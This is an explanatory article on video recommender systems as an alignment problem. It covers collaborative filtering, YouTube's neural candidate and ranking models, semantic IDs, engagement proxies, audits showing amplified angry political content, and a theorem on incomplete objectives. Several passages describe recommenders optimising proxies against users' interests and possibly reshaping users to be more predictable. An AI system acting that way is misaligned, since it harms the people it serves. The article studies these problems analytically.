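# Video recommender systems as an AI safety concern: feedback loops, harmful content and the classifiers meant to suppress it

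## What a recommender system is and why it is studied as a safety problem

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. On YouTube it fills the homepage and the "Up Next" panel shown with a playing video. On TikTok it fills the For You feed, an endless scroll of short clips. Shops, music services and news sites use recommenders too. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out. It can therefore show users videos they did not know existed.

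Recommender systems date from the mid-1990s, when Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum, had more posts than anyone could read. One of the first, GroupLens, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and then tried to predict which posts each reader would rate highly, according to *Beyond Engagement*, a report by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups.

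### Filling in a missing entry

Collaborative filtering means recommending to a person what people with similar histories have watched. For example, suppose four viewers have each rated the same five videos from one to five stars, except that one viewer, Dev, has not yet seen the jazz concert.

| Viewer | Tennis match | Tennis lesson | Cooking | Car repair | Jazz concert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
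| Ana | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? |

The recommender first compares Dev with each of the others on the four videos that everyone has rated, adding up the differences in stars. Ana differs from Dev by 2 stars in total, Ben by 3 and Chloe by 12. It then averages their three ratings of the jazz concert, giving more weight to people whose ratings are closer to Dev's. One simple rule weights each person by one divided by their difference, which gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/12, or 6 to 4 to 1. The predicted rating is (6×5 + 4×4 + 1×1) ÷ 11, about 4.3 stars, so the concert goes on Dev's homepage.

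That calculation doesn't use any information about tennis or music, so the answer would be the same if the column headings were serial numbers. YouTube gives a similar example in its own description of its system. If people who like the tennis videos you watch also enjoy jazz, it may recommend jazz to you, even if you have never watched any.

Few viewers give star ratings, so real systems infer preferences mostly from behaviour, such as whether a person clicked and how long they stayed. Platforms have billions of videos to choose from, so they first narrow them to a few hundred candidates and then rank the candidates. They also use information about the user and the video, and they predict several responses at once. Meta's models, for example, separately estimate the chance that a user will like an item, comment on it or watch it to the end, and Meta combines the estimates into one ranking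 score. This description of Meta's system comes from *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), a federal judge's ruling on a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors.

A popularity list would use only the average of the jazz column, 3.3 stars, and show everyone the same result, which rates the concert too low for Dev and too high for anyone like Chloe. YouTube worked roughly this way in 2008, ranking videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, so someone who mostly watched cooking might open the site to sport and music. YouTube says that few people watched those videos and that most viewing came from searches and links shared elsewhere. It has since dropped the Trending page, but *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022-2025)* (2025) preserves three years of it for researchers.

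The other old method orders posts by time, newest first, usually from accounts the user has chosen to follow, and needs no prediction. *Declaration of Alexandra Veitch* (2024), by YouTube's public policy director for the Americas, argued in an earlier round of the California litigation that a teenager preparing for a college entrance exam wants the best video on the subject, not necessarily the newest or the most liked. Veitch was defending a product, but the point seems right for a library of billions of videos. It is weaker for a feed of friends' news, where the newest item is often the one people came for.

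### How much viewing recommendations drive

YouTube says that recommendations drive "a significant amount" of its viewing, more than channel subscriptions or search, but gives no percentage. The usual figure, 70% of all watch time, comes from a 2018 company statement that appears as a headline on Tubefilter's *suggested videos* page, and is too old to rely on. Less direct evidence comes from EMARKETER's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential*, which reports that only 3% of users go to a creator's channel to find something to watch.

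For 2025 the firmest numbers concern YouTube's rivals. They come from an antitrust trial in which the US government accused Meta of monopolising social networking. TikTok users spend more than 70% of their time in the For You feed, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time looking at content from friends, and 7% of their Instagram time. Short videos from strangers, which an algorithm picks, have taken most of the rest. (Meta wanted the friends' share to look small, since its defence was that it competes with TikTok and YouTube. Still, the court accepted the figures after a six-week trial.)

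Total viewing time is large, whatever the exact share. The research agency Digital i estimated that average daily viewing on YouTube across 20 countries rose from 87.2 minutes in 2024 to 99.1 minutes in 2025 (Sharecast News, 2026).

### Engagement, proxies, loops and amplification

Engagement is the behaviour that a platform records, such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and comments. It is easy to collect and arrives within seconds, so it is the natural thing to train on. But it is not quite what designers or users want, so a system that maximises it has a proxy objective, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of what they care about.

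Early recommenders often showed people whatever they were most likely to click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) call clickbait one of the earliest recognised examples of a misaligned recommender. Companies responded by measuring time spent as well as clicks, as YouTube did from 2012. The same paper warns that such a switch may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

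A proxy can also favour someone other than the viewer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recommender Systems II* (2019), from a data-mining course, asks when the owner of a system would rather recommend one item than another that the user is more likely to choose. This can happen when the less likely choice earns more on average. If a viewer has a 50% chance of choosing video A, which earns the platform 1 cent, and a 20% chance of choosing video B, which earns 3 cents, then A is worth 0.5 cents on average and B is worth 0.6. An owner who cares only about revenue recommends B. In practice the link to revenue is looser. Stray and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that services funded by advertising often choose content and adverts with separate systems that have different objectives.

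Suppose Dev watches the recommended jazz concert to the end. The empty cell fills with a high number, and when the next tennis fan arrives, Dev's row counts as further evidence that tennis fans like jazz. But Dev watched the concert because it was on the homepage. If the homepage had offered a chess video instead, the table would have an entry for chess and none for jazz. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. The loop does no harm if Dev loves jazz, but the data no longer distinguish videos that viewers would have looked for from those they watched only because they were recommended.

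The last term, amplification, is the extra exposure that a recommender gives to some content compared with a stated baseline. The same feed can amplify content by one baseline and reduce its exposure by another. For example, a platform might give 30 of every 1,000 recommendations to videos about miracle cures. If the same users would have seen 10 such videos per 1,000 in a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, the recommender amplifies miracle cures threefold. If a list of the most popular videos would have contained 60 per 1,000, the recommender halves their exposure compared with that list. If the baseline gives every uploaded video an equal chance, and miracle cures make up one upload in 1,000, the amplification is thirtyfold.

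The equal-chances baseline gives odd results, though it may sound like the fairest of these. ICTbusiness' *YouTube reaches 29 billion videos as music and Shorts dominate viewing* reported that the research firm Omdia put the number of videos on YouTube at 29 billion in December 2025 and found that the least-watched 99% get 9% of viewing time. The remaining 1% therefore gets 91 times an equal share, so nearly everything that people watch counts as amplified. A chronological feed is biased towards whoever posts most often. It therefore means little to say that an algorithm "amplifies" something without stating the baseline.

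### Why AI safety researchers took an interest

In AI research, alignment is the problem of getting a system to act on the values of the people it is supposed to serve. Much of the early work on it concerned future machines or toy environments. Recommenders were already running on a very large scale, and they optimised heavily for a slightly wrong target, which is what worries alignment researchers.

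In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon made this case in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, written for effective altruists, who try to work out where effort does the most good. They argued that the big platforms optimise for what is easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent, and that these metrics are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They wanted systems that serve what a person would choose with more information and more time to think. They estimated that people spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million person-years a year. If misaligned recommendations make that time even 1% worse, the loss is equivalent to a million years of healthy life annually. This estimate depends almost entirely on the 1%, which is a guess, and Vendrov admitted to "very low confidence" that the numbers meant anything.

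Their main argument, however, was that recommenders share technical problems with the more powerful AI systems that might come later, so progress on one should help with the other. With billions of users, researchers would also find out quickly what works. One shared problem is manipulation by outsiders. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly attack the big ranking systems, which tests their robustness harder than any in-house team could. Another is learning from human feedback, because platforms have an enormous amount of it and its quality varies widely.

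There are reasonable objections, some of which Vendrov and Nixon raised themselves. Success with recommenders could create false confidence if the methods stop working on more capable systems. A company could also use a tool for reducing anger to increase it. The work might happen anyway, since companies stand to gain from recommendations that users are glad of. The analogy is also limited, because the AI systems that alignment researchers fear most would make plans in situations nobody had foreseen, whereas a collaborative filter estimates missing values in a table. In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon conceded in a note added to their essay that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". They kept the argument about shared problems, which does not depend on that evidence.

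In a 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues named the subject the "recommender alignment problem" and widened it. They argued that recommendations should fit the goals of users, designers and society as a whole, which can conflict. They also found a common routine in how companies had handled past problems. Staff notice a category of bad content such as clickbait, collect labelled examples, train a model to recognise it and adjust the rankings. This has worked for a number of problems, but it deals with them one at a time, often after they have spread, and it favours those that designers and their friends happen to notice.

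The 2022 paper by Stray and colleagues, whose authors include employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, adds that a list of harms to avoid is not enough, because a recommender has to maximise something, and if that is not engagement, someone must decide what it should be. Users' stated wishes do not always settle the matter. Suppose a user asks for dieting videos, and the platform can infer that this person has an eating disorder, which research suggests the videos will make worse. The paper leaves open whether the platform may, or even must, refuse.

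A recommender may also change the people whose behaviour it learns from, which is unusual among learned systems. A program that labels photographs, for example, does not alter the photographs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a recommender could come to systematically make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to please.

### Pushing or passing on

The dispute over how much harm recommenders do in practice is mostly about causes. One view is that they push people towards bad content. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) says that systems built to maximise viewing time have drawn people into "vortices" of radical material, including far-right extremism on YouTube. The other view is that recommenders mostly serve existing demand. YouTube maintains that what people watch in news and politics reflects preferences that also show up in their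 other online habits.

Judge Davila came close to the second view in the California case. The platforms had argued that their personalised feeds were a form of speech, and Davila explained that they probably were not, because they were "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. In the same ruling, he accepted that recommenders may promote material on self-harm that the platforms' own rules condemn.

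Viewing records alone can't show whether a recommendation created a taste or revealed one that already existed. Dev had never asked for jazz, and Dev's row in the table would be the same in either case.

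## How a video reaches the screen

YouTube selects videos for a user in two stages. Candidate generation narrows billions of videos to a few hundred, and ranking scores and orders those. YouTube needs both because scoring every video in detail would take far too long for a user waiting for the page to load. Its published designs have kept this division since 2016, although much within each stage has changed.

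### The 2016 design

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a pair of neural networks, one for each stage. The design is now outdated, but later systems are easiest to understand as changes to it. It replaced matrix factorisation, according to *Covington 2016*, a set of online notes on the paper. Matrix factorisation fills in a table like Dev's by giving every viewer and every video a short list of numbers, called a vector. It chooses the numbers so that combining a viewer's vector with a video's reproduces the known entries, then uses them to predict the missing ones.

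The 2016 design kept the vectors and treated candidate generation as classification. A program that classifies photographs picks one label from a list, such as "cat" or "bicycle". Here every video was a label, and the network had to pick the one that the user would watch next. PyImageSearch (2023), a tutorial site, writes the formula as:

P(wₜ = i | U, C) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u), where j runs over all videos in V

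The left side is the probability that wₜ, the video watched at time t, is video i, given the user U and the context C. On the right, u is a vector that summarises the user and the context, vᵢ is the vector for video i, and V is the collection of all videos. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. Exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of this product, which makes every score positive. Dividing by the sum over all videos makes the probabilities add up to one. The whole operation is called a softmax.

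Suppose Dev's vector u is (2, 1) and the collection holds only three videos.

| Video | Vector vᵢ | Dot product with u | exp | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis final | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 67% |
| Jazz concert | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.4 | 24% |
| Cooking | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 9% |

The real system used vectors of 256 numbers and a collection of a million videos, according to the study notes *Video Recommednation* (sic). Training adjusted all the numbers so that the video a person watched next got a higher probability. Adding up a million terms for every training example would have been too slow, so the engineers compared the watched video with a sample of several thousand others.

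The Morning Paper's blog summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, explains how the network produced u. It averaged the vectors of the videos the user had recently watched, did the same for the words in recent searches, added facts such as location, and passed the result through several layers. Averaging discards order, so watching tennis and then jazz gave the same result as watching jazz and then tennis. When recommending videos, the system could ignore the sum at the bottom of the formula, because it is the same for every video. The best candidates are therefore the videos with the largest dot products, and there are fast methods for finding them.

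The ranking network had a similar architecture but used hundreds of features describing each video and the user's history with it. This was feasible because the network scored only a few hundred candidates. The most useful features described how the user had interacted with that video and similar ones before. The network predicted watch time.

Old videos have had longer to collect views, so a model trained on past viewing tends to favour them. The engineers corrected for this by giving the network the age of each training example as an input, then setting that age to zero when it made recommendations. But the candidate network still learned each video's vector only from who had watched it. As in Dev's table, each video was just an arbitrary identifier, and a video that nobody had watched had no useful vector.

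### From serial numbers to semantic IDs

Li, Salah and colleagues (2026) explain in *IDs That Mean Something* that serial numbers were the norm across the industry for most of two decades. Serial numbers make items easy to look up, but nothing learned about one item carries over to a similar one, and the table of vectors grows with the catalogue. At YouTube, the table grew much larger than the rest of the model. In the company's best candidate model before the change, the neural network accounted for only 0.4% of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

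That figure comes from *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and YouTube. PLUM is a candidate generator built on a pretrained language model, and by October 2025 it was in production for both long videos and Shorts. Language models process text as small units called tokens, so the engineers first had to turn each video into a few tokens, known as a semantic ID.

Other models first condense a video's title, description, transcript, sound and sampled frames into a vector, then round the vector in stages, from coarse to fine, according to a talk by YouTube's Devansh Tandon (Tandon (2025), in *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*). Suppose the vector were a single number, 7.3, and the first list of allowed values were 0, 5 and 10. The nearest is 5, the second on the list, so the first token of the video's ID is 2. Subtracting 5 leaves 2.3. If the second list is −2,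 0 and 2, the nearest value is 2, the third on the list, so the second token is 3 and the ID is (2, 3). A video at 4.9 would get (2, 2), which shares the first token because the two videos are roughly alike. A video at 7.1 would also get (2, 3), so the system could not tell it apart from the first.

Real IDs have about eight tokens. In Tandon's example, the first token might separate sport from music, and later ones might narrow sport down to volleyball. The rounding produces these categories without anyone defining them, and the engineers find out what they mean by looking at samples.

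So far this uses only what is in the video. Collaborative filtering enters through an extra term in the training of the IDs, which raises the following fraction for each video i:

exp(sim(pᵢ, pᵢ⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(pᵢ, pⱼ))

Here pᵢ is the vector for video i, pᵢ⁺ is the vector for a video that people often watched along with it, sim is the dot product, and j runs over the other videos in the same training batch. The formula is the 2016 softmax with a second video in place of the user. Raising the fraction pulls together the vectors of videos that share an audience and pushes the rest apart. If tennis fans keep watching jazz, tennis and jazz videos will come to have similar IDs, provided the model can recognise them from their content.

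In a simplified test by He and colleagues, the video a person watched next was among the model's top ten guesses 14.4% of the time with the full method and 12.6% without the co-watching term. Dropping the term also left more videos sharing an ID. A new video gets its ID from its content alone, without waiting for viewers, but past viewing has already determined which features of the content shape that ID.

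### Continuing a watch history

The engineers then further trained a model from Google's Gemini family on about 260 billion tokens. Half of the examples were watch histories, written as a series of semantic IDs with details such as the channel, the fraction watched and the hours since viewing. The other half linked IDs to words, in sentences that gave a video's ID along with its title or topics. The version that YouTube tested most has about 4.2 billion parameters but uses only a little over 900 million of them to process each token.

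A final round of training taught the model to recommend. Given a user's roughly 100 most recent watches and the current context, it had to produce the ID of a video that the user then clicked. Training lowered this quantity:

−r(user, v) × Σₜ log P(sidₜ | context, history, earlier tokens)

In this formula, v is the clicked video, sidₜ is the t-th token of its ID, and P is the probability the model gave that token. The factor r is a "handcrafted reward signal", a score that YouTube's engineers designed to set how much each click counts. A click with r = 2 counts twice as much in training as a click with r = 1, and a click with r = 0 has no effect. In practice, to save computing time, the engineers chose examples according to r and then gave the chosen ones equal weight.

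When a user opens the app, the model generates video IDs one token at a time, keeping many promising partial IDs and extending each. Software then looks up the matching videos. Fewer than 5% of the IDs match no video. The matching videos go to the ranker, along with candidates from YouTube's other generators.

Calling this a language model may mislead readers about where its skill comes from. He et al. trained four versions, with and without the Gemini starting point and with and without the further training on YouTube data. The table shows how often the next video watched was among each version's top ten guesses.

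| Starting point | No further training on YouTube data | Further training on YouTube data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pretrained language model | 0.23 | 0.28 |

General knowledge of language helped, but it added only 0.01 once a model had trained on YouTube's own histories and metadata. The experiment does not separate the effect of the histories from that of the metadata.

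PLUM's recommendations drew 42% more clicks than the older model's for long videos and 33% more for Shorts. They were also more varied: for Shorts, 95% of what PLUM showed was spread across 13 times as many videos as with the older model. Viewers watched a larger fraction of each long video PLUM recommended but spent 28% less time on it, which suggests that PLUM picked much shorter ones. The effect on the site as a whole was small. In the fairest test, which compared adding PLUM's candidates with adding the same number from the older model, PLUM raised views by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts.

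### Systems reported in 2026

PLUM as first published covered only candidate generation, and Tandon described language-model ranking in 2025 as an experiment. By September 2026, YouTube's rankers used semantic IDs too. *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan et al., 2026) reports that the homepage ranker no longer keeps a separate vector for each video. It instead learns vectors for the beginnings of semantic IDs, so all jazz videos might share one vector and a subset of them another. The paper calls this "collaborative identity". It is still collaborative filtering, since the vectors are learned from what people watched, but each vector now belongs to a group of similar videos. Overall results stayed level, while clicks on recent videos rose by about 1%. The ranker can also turn an ID back into an approximation of the original content vector, which helped most with new users.

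*LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (Collins, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system much like PLUM that Snapchat launched for its short videos. It is built on a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters and uses PLUM's co-watching term. Viewing time was 0.37% higher than with an earlier system that also generated IDs. Only about a third of Snapchat's videos have a unique ID, so an ID usually stands for a cluster of videos. A later step chooses videos from the cluster, and a separate ranker then orders them.

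Netflix has put a language model in the ranking stage. *GenRec* (2026) describes a version that scores a large set of candidates in one pass, which takes less compute than generating them token by token. It also lists related systems at Spotify and Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind Kwai. Kuaishou's OneReason, the starting model for the *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026), is a single model that uses semantic IDs for short videos, live streams, products and adverts.

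### Consequences for safety

Recommending a video by its content requires less data from viewers. Tandon said results for videos uploaded in the past day or week got much better. This helps a new channel or a hospital's clip about an outbreak. But a harmful upload could also reach its audience sooner, before early viewers have had time to abandon or report it. If groups of videos share vectors, a fabricated health video in a popular genre would at first be recommended based on how viewers responded to the genre's honest videos.

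Access to a video's content could help more. Viewing records may not distinguish a video about recovering from an eating disorder from one that encourages it, because the same people may watch both. A transcript usually does, and outside researchers have already used language models to rerank YouTube's recommendations based on transcript summaries, as in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026). But much of that detail may not survive compression into eight tokens. When a member of Tandon's audience asked whether the IDs would register a small but important object in a frame, Tandon replied that it was "hard to know exactly". The IDs are trained to preserve general content and to group videos with a shared audience, not to separate true claims from false ones. If people who watch a vaccine myth also tend to watch the rebuttal, the co-watching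 term will push the two videos' IDs closer together.

A generator also needs new controls. In older systems, engineers could remove unwanted videos from the index before the search began. A language model has no such index. In *Vectorizing the Trie*, Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026) warn that it will readily generate IDs for videos that are out of date or legally restricted. They store the permitted IDs as a branching tree and, at each step, set the probability of any token that leads off the tree to zero. On YouTube, they limited a model to about 20 million videos from the past seven days. Every ID it generated met this limit, and views of such videos rose by 5.1%. The same method could keep a list of harmful videos out of the candidates, but it doesn't identify which videos belong on the list, and a banned video that shares an ID with a permitted one would need a further check.

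The feedback loop from Dev's jazz concert remains, because PLUM trains on clicks and people can click only on what YouTube has shown them. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) argues that language models worsen the loop, because they absorb the skew in raw viewing logs more thoroughly than simpler models and then produce even more skewed logs. It cites as evidence that a larger version of PLUM did no better than the 900-million-parameter version. He et al., who developed PLUM, attribute this to the larger model having got through only 57% of the training data when the computing budget ran out. Their explanation seems enough to account for the result, so the claim that language models worsen the loop remains plausible but unproven.

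The kind of target has not changed either. A semantic ID does not record whether a video was worth watching. In PLUM, that judgement enters through the reward r, which people at YouTube write by hand. The ranker has its own reward. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the ranker on YouTube's watch page, Gemini agents now propose changes to the reward and test them on live traffic, while engineers supply the initial idea and review the results.

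## What the ranking is trained to maximise

YouTube has changed its ranking target more than once, each time because the old one favoured videos that viewers turned out not to value. At first it relied on clicks. In 2011, YouTube says, it learned that clicking on a video doesn't mean watching it. Its example is a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match, who clicks on a video that seems to show it and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is another fan talking. The fan clicks several times before finding the footage, and a system trained on clicks counts each click as a success.

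YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20%, and the company kept the change. A fall makes sense if many of the earlier views had lasted a few seconds, because a fan who finds the right footage on the first try clicks once instead of four times. But it doesn't prove that viewers were happier, because people also click less when they spend the evening watching one long video.

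An hour spent learning a language adds as much watch time as an hour spent staying up too late with random videos. YouTube gives roughly this example to explain why it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewings are never rated, so a model trained on the responses predicts the ratings other viewers would have given. YouTube still uses clicks and watch time alongside the predicted ratings.

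### Predicting watch time from clicks

The 2016 ranking network predicted watch time indirectly, using logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no questions such as whether a user will click on a video. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), the engineers weighted each impression (one showing of a video to a user) by the time the user spent watching if they clicked, and gave it a weight of one if they didn't.

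Suppose a video has N impressions and k clicks, and viewers watch it for T seconds in total. If the model gives every impression the same probability q of a click, training chooses the q that maximises:

T × log q + (N − k) × log(1 − q)

The first term comes from the clicked impressions, whose weights add up to T, and the second from the unclicked ones. At the maximum the slope is zero, so T/q = (N − k)/(1 − q), which rearranges to:

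q/(1 − q) = T/(N − k)

The left side is the model's learned odds of a click. The right side is total watch time divided by the number of unclicked impressions. YouTube wanted T/N, the average watch time per impression, which is close to the right side when few people click.

| Video | Impressions | Clicks | Seconds per click | Learned odds | True seconds per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
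| A | 1,000 | 20 | 300 | 6,000/980 ≈ 6.1 | 6.0 |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 3,000/900 ≈ 3.3 | 3.0 |
| C | 1,000 | 500 | 8 | 4,000/500 = 8.0 | 4.0 |

Video B gets five times as many clicks as video A, so ranking by click rate puts B first. Ranking by the learned odds puts A first, because its viewers watch for ten times as long. The real network computes separate odds for each impression, but the same algebra applies.

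The learned odds equal the true average multiplied by 1/(1 − k/N), so the error grows with the click rate, k/N. The odds are 2% too high for A, 11% too high for B and twice the true figure for C, which puts C above A even though people watch A for longer on average. The error favours the high-click videos that watch time was supposed to hold back. In a simulation, *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* found almost no error when one impression in a thousand led to a click. When half of impressions did, the model estimated 12.6 against a true value of 6.3.

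In a feed like TikTok's, videos start automatically, so the method has no rare click to use. The same tutorial notes that such platforms have adapted the method by replacing the click with another rare event, watching for longer than some threshold.

### Several predictions, one score

By 2019, YouTube's ranker for the "Up Next" panel separately predicted many kinds of user behaviour for each candidate video. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, divide these into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The ranker combined the predictions into one score by "weighted multiplication", using weights that engineers tuned by hand to get good results on both engagement and satisfaction.

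One common form of weighted multiplication raises each prediction to a power, its weight, and multiplies the results. Suppose the ranker predicts 6 seconds of viewing and 3 stars for one video, and 4 seconds and 4.5 stars for another. If both weights are 1, the videos tie at 18. If the weight on stars rises to 2, the second video scores higher, 81 to 54. If it falls to 0.5, the first scores higher, about 10.4 to 8.5. Engineers can use live tests to measure how each setting affects viewing and ratings, but someone still has to decide how to weigh viewing time against ratings.

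A single network can predict several outcomes poorly when they have little in common, since features that help predict clicks may not help predict ratings. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the network several small sub-networks, called experts, and trained it to combine them differently for each outcome. Compared with a smaller conventional network, the version with eight experts increased time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%. A conventional network using as much computation as the eight-expert version increased them by 0.10% and 1.89%.

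The ranker also corrects for screen position. People click more on videos near the top of a list, partly because those videos suit them better and partly because they are at the top. To separate the two effects, the engineers added a small side network that takes the video's position and the device type as inputs. During training, the ranker adds this network's output to the main network's prediction. If the top slot triples the odds of a click on any video, the side network can learn that effect, leaving the main network to learn how much the viewer wants the video. When YouTube makes recommendations, it treats the position as unknown. Adding the side network raised engagement by 0.24%, whereas giving the position to the main network as another input lowered it by 0.07%.

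The correction adjusts for a video's position on the page but does not account for videos that were never shown. Dev's jazz concert might get less credit because it was at the top of the page, but the chess video that YouTube never showed would still have no clicks to learn from.

YouTube's later paper, *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), describes a way to learn how to combine the predictions. The stated goal is long-term user satisfaction.

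### What "satisfied engagement" means in 2026

YouTube's recent papers often report their results as satisfaction but give few details of how YouTube measures it. In *Tokens are All You Need*, Li and colleagues use "Online Satisfied Engagement", which they define as a proprietary composite that reflects prolonged watch time and positive interactions such as likes and saves. The definition doesn't mention surveys. Giving the homepage and watch-page rankers a better description of each video's content raised the metric by 0.22% on the homepage and 0.80% on the watch page. An outsider can't tell whether viewers watched for longer, liked more videos or did some of both. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) reports significant gains in both engagement and satisfaction in all its live experiments on YouTube, but some of the exact formulas are confidential.

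The mixture of measures matters because each can change independently. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes a live test of a new watch-time model for short videos. Users skipped 6.2% fewer videos within the first three seconds, and the number of videos per session rose from 28.5 to 31.2. Total viewing time hardly changed, and likes did not rise to match. Whether this counts as an improvement in "satisfied engagement" would depend on the weight given to each measure.

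### What people engage with and what they say they want

The best direct comparison between engagement and stated wishes comes from Twitter. In early 2023 its ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users that February. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

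The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's choices and the chronological ones, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
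| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so engagement ranking does reflect what people want to some extent. The exception was politics, where the algorithm chose angrier tweets than those in the chronological feed, and users wanted them less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed, so measuring only time spent would have missed the problem.

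The comparison with the chronological feed also rules out the explanation that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts. Both sets of tweets reflect whom the person follows, although the algorithm can add tweets from elsewhere. Users' answers about individual tweets suggest that they had no unstated preference for the angrier posts.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

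This feed is only a rough guide to what a platform could do, because engagement ranking had already picked about half of the twenty tweets, whereas a platform could search a much larger pool for polite posts by political opponents. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit captured a single moment, so it can't show how writers would adapt to a different ranking.

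A later audit points to particular kinds of engagement as the likely cause. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024, comparing users' stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

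Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that fitted people's values. The posts people replied to fitted their values much less well, perhaps because people reply to argue. Twitter's published code from 2023 used manually set weights that gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If X still does something similar, a user who argues with a post may get more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues did not test this experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

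### How an incomplete target can lower true value

A more general argument is that any target that leaves something out can do harm if a system pursues it far enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this and uses content recommendation as its example. In the example, a recommender's designer cares about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easier to measure than the other three. The designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

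The numbers below are invented, but they follow this rule. The system starts with a feed high in diversity and well-being, and none of the four quantities can go below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Target | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

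The target rises throughout. True value rises with it at first, because the feed was short of revenue and good engagement, then falls below where it started. It falls because, as long as any diversity remains, the system can reduce it a little and use the freed attention to raise revenue. The target reaches its maximum only when everything outside it is as low as it can go.

In this example the damage stops at zero, but the theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, maximising any fixed, incomplete target eventually pushes true value below any chosen level. The first assumptions are that people always prefer more of each good thing and that the good things compete for limited resources. Going too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad, as when each extra unit is worth less and less relative to the resources it uses. At least one of the omitted things must be able to fall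 very low. The system must also keep optimising until its target is as high as possible, and nobody may change the target along the way.

Real recommenders don't meet all of these conditions. YouTube changes its targets, and its engineers stop well short of a perfect maximum. The goods also don't always compete. If a better model shows Dev a good tennis lesson instead of car repairs, revenue and well-being may both go up. The theorem describes the end point of unlimited optimisation, so it can't be used to work out whether YouTube's feed is before or after the midway row.

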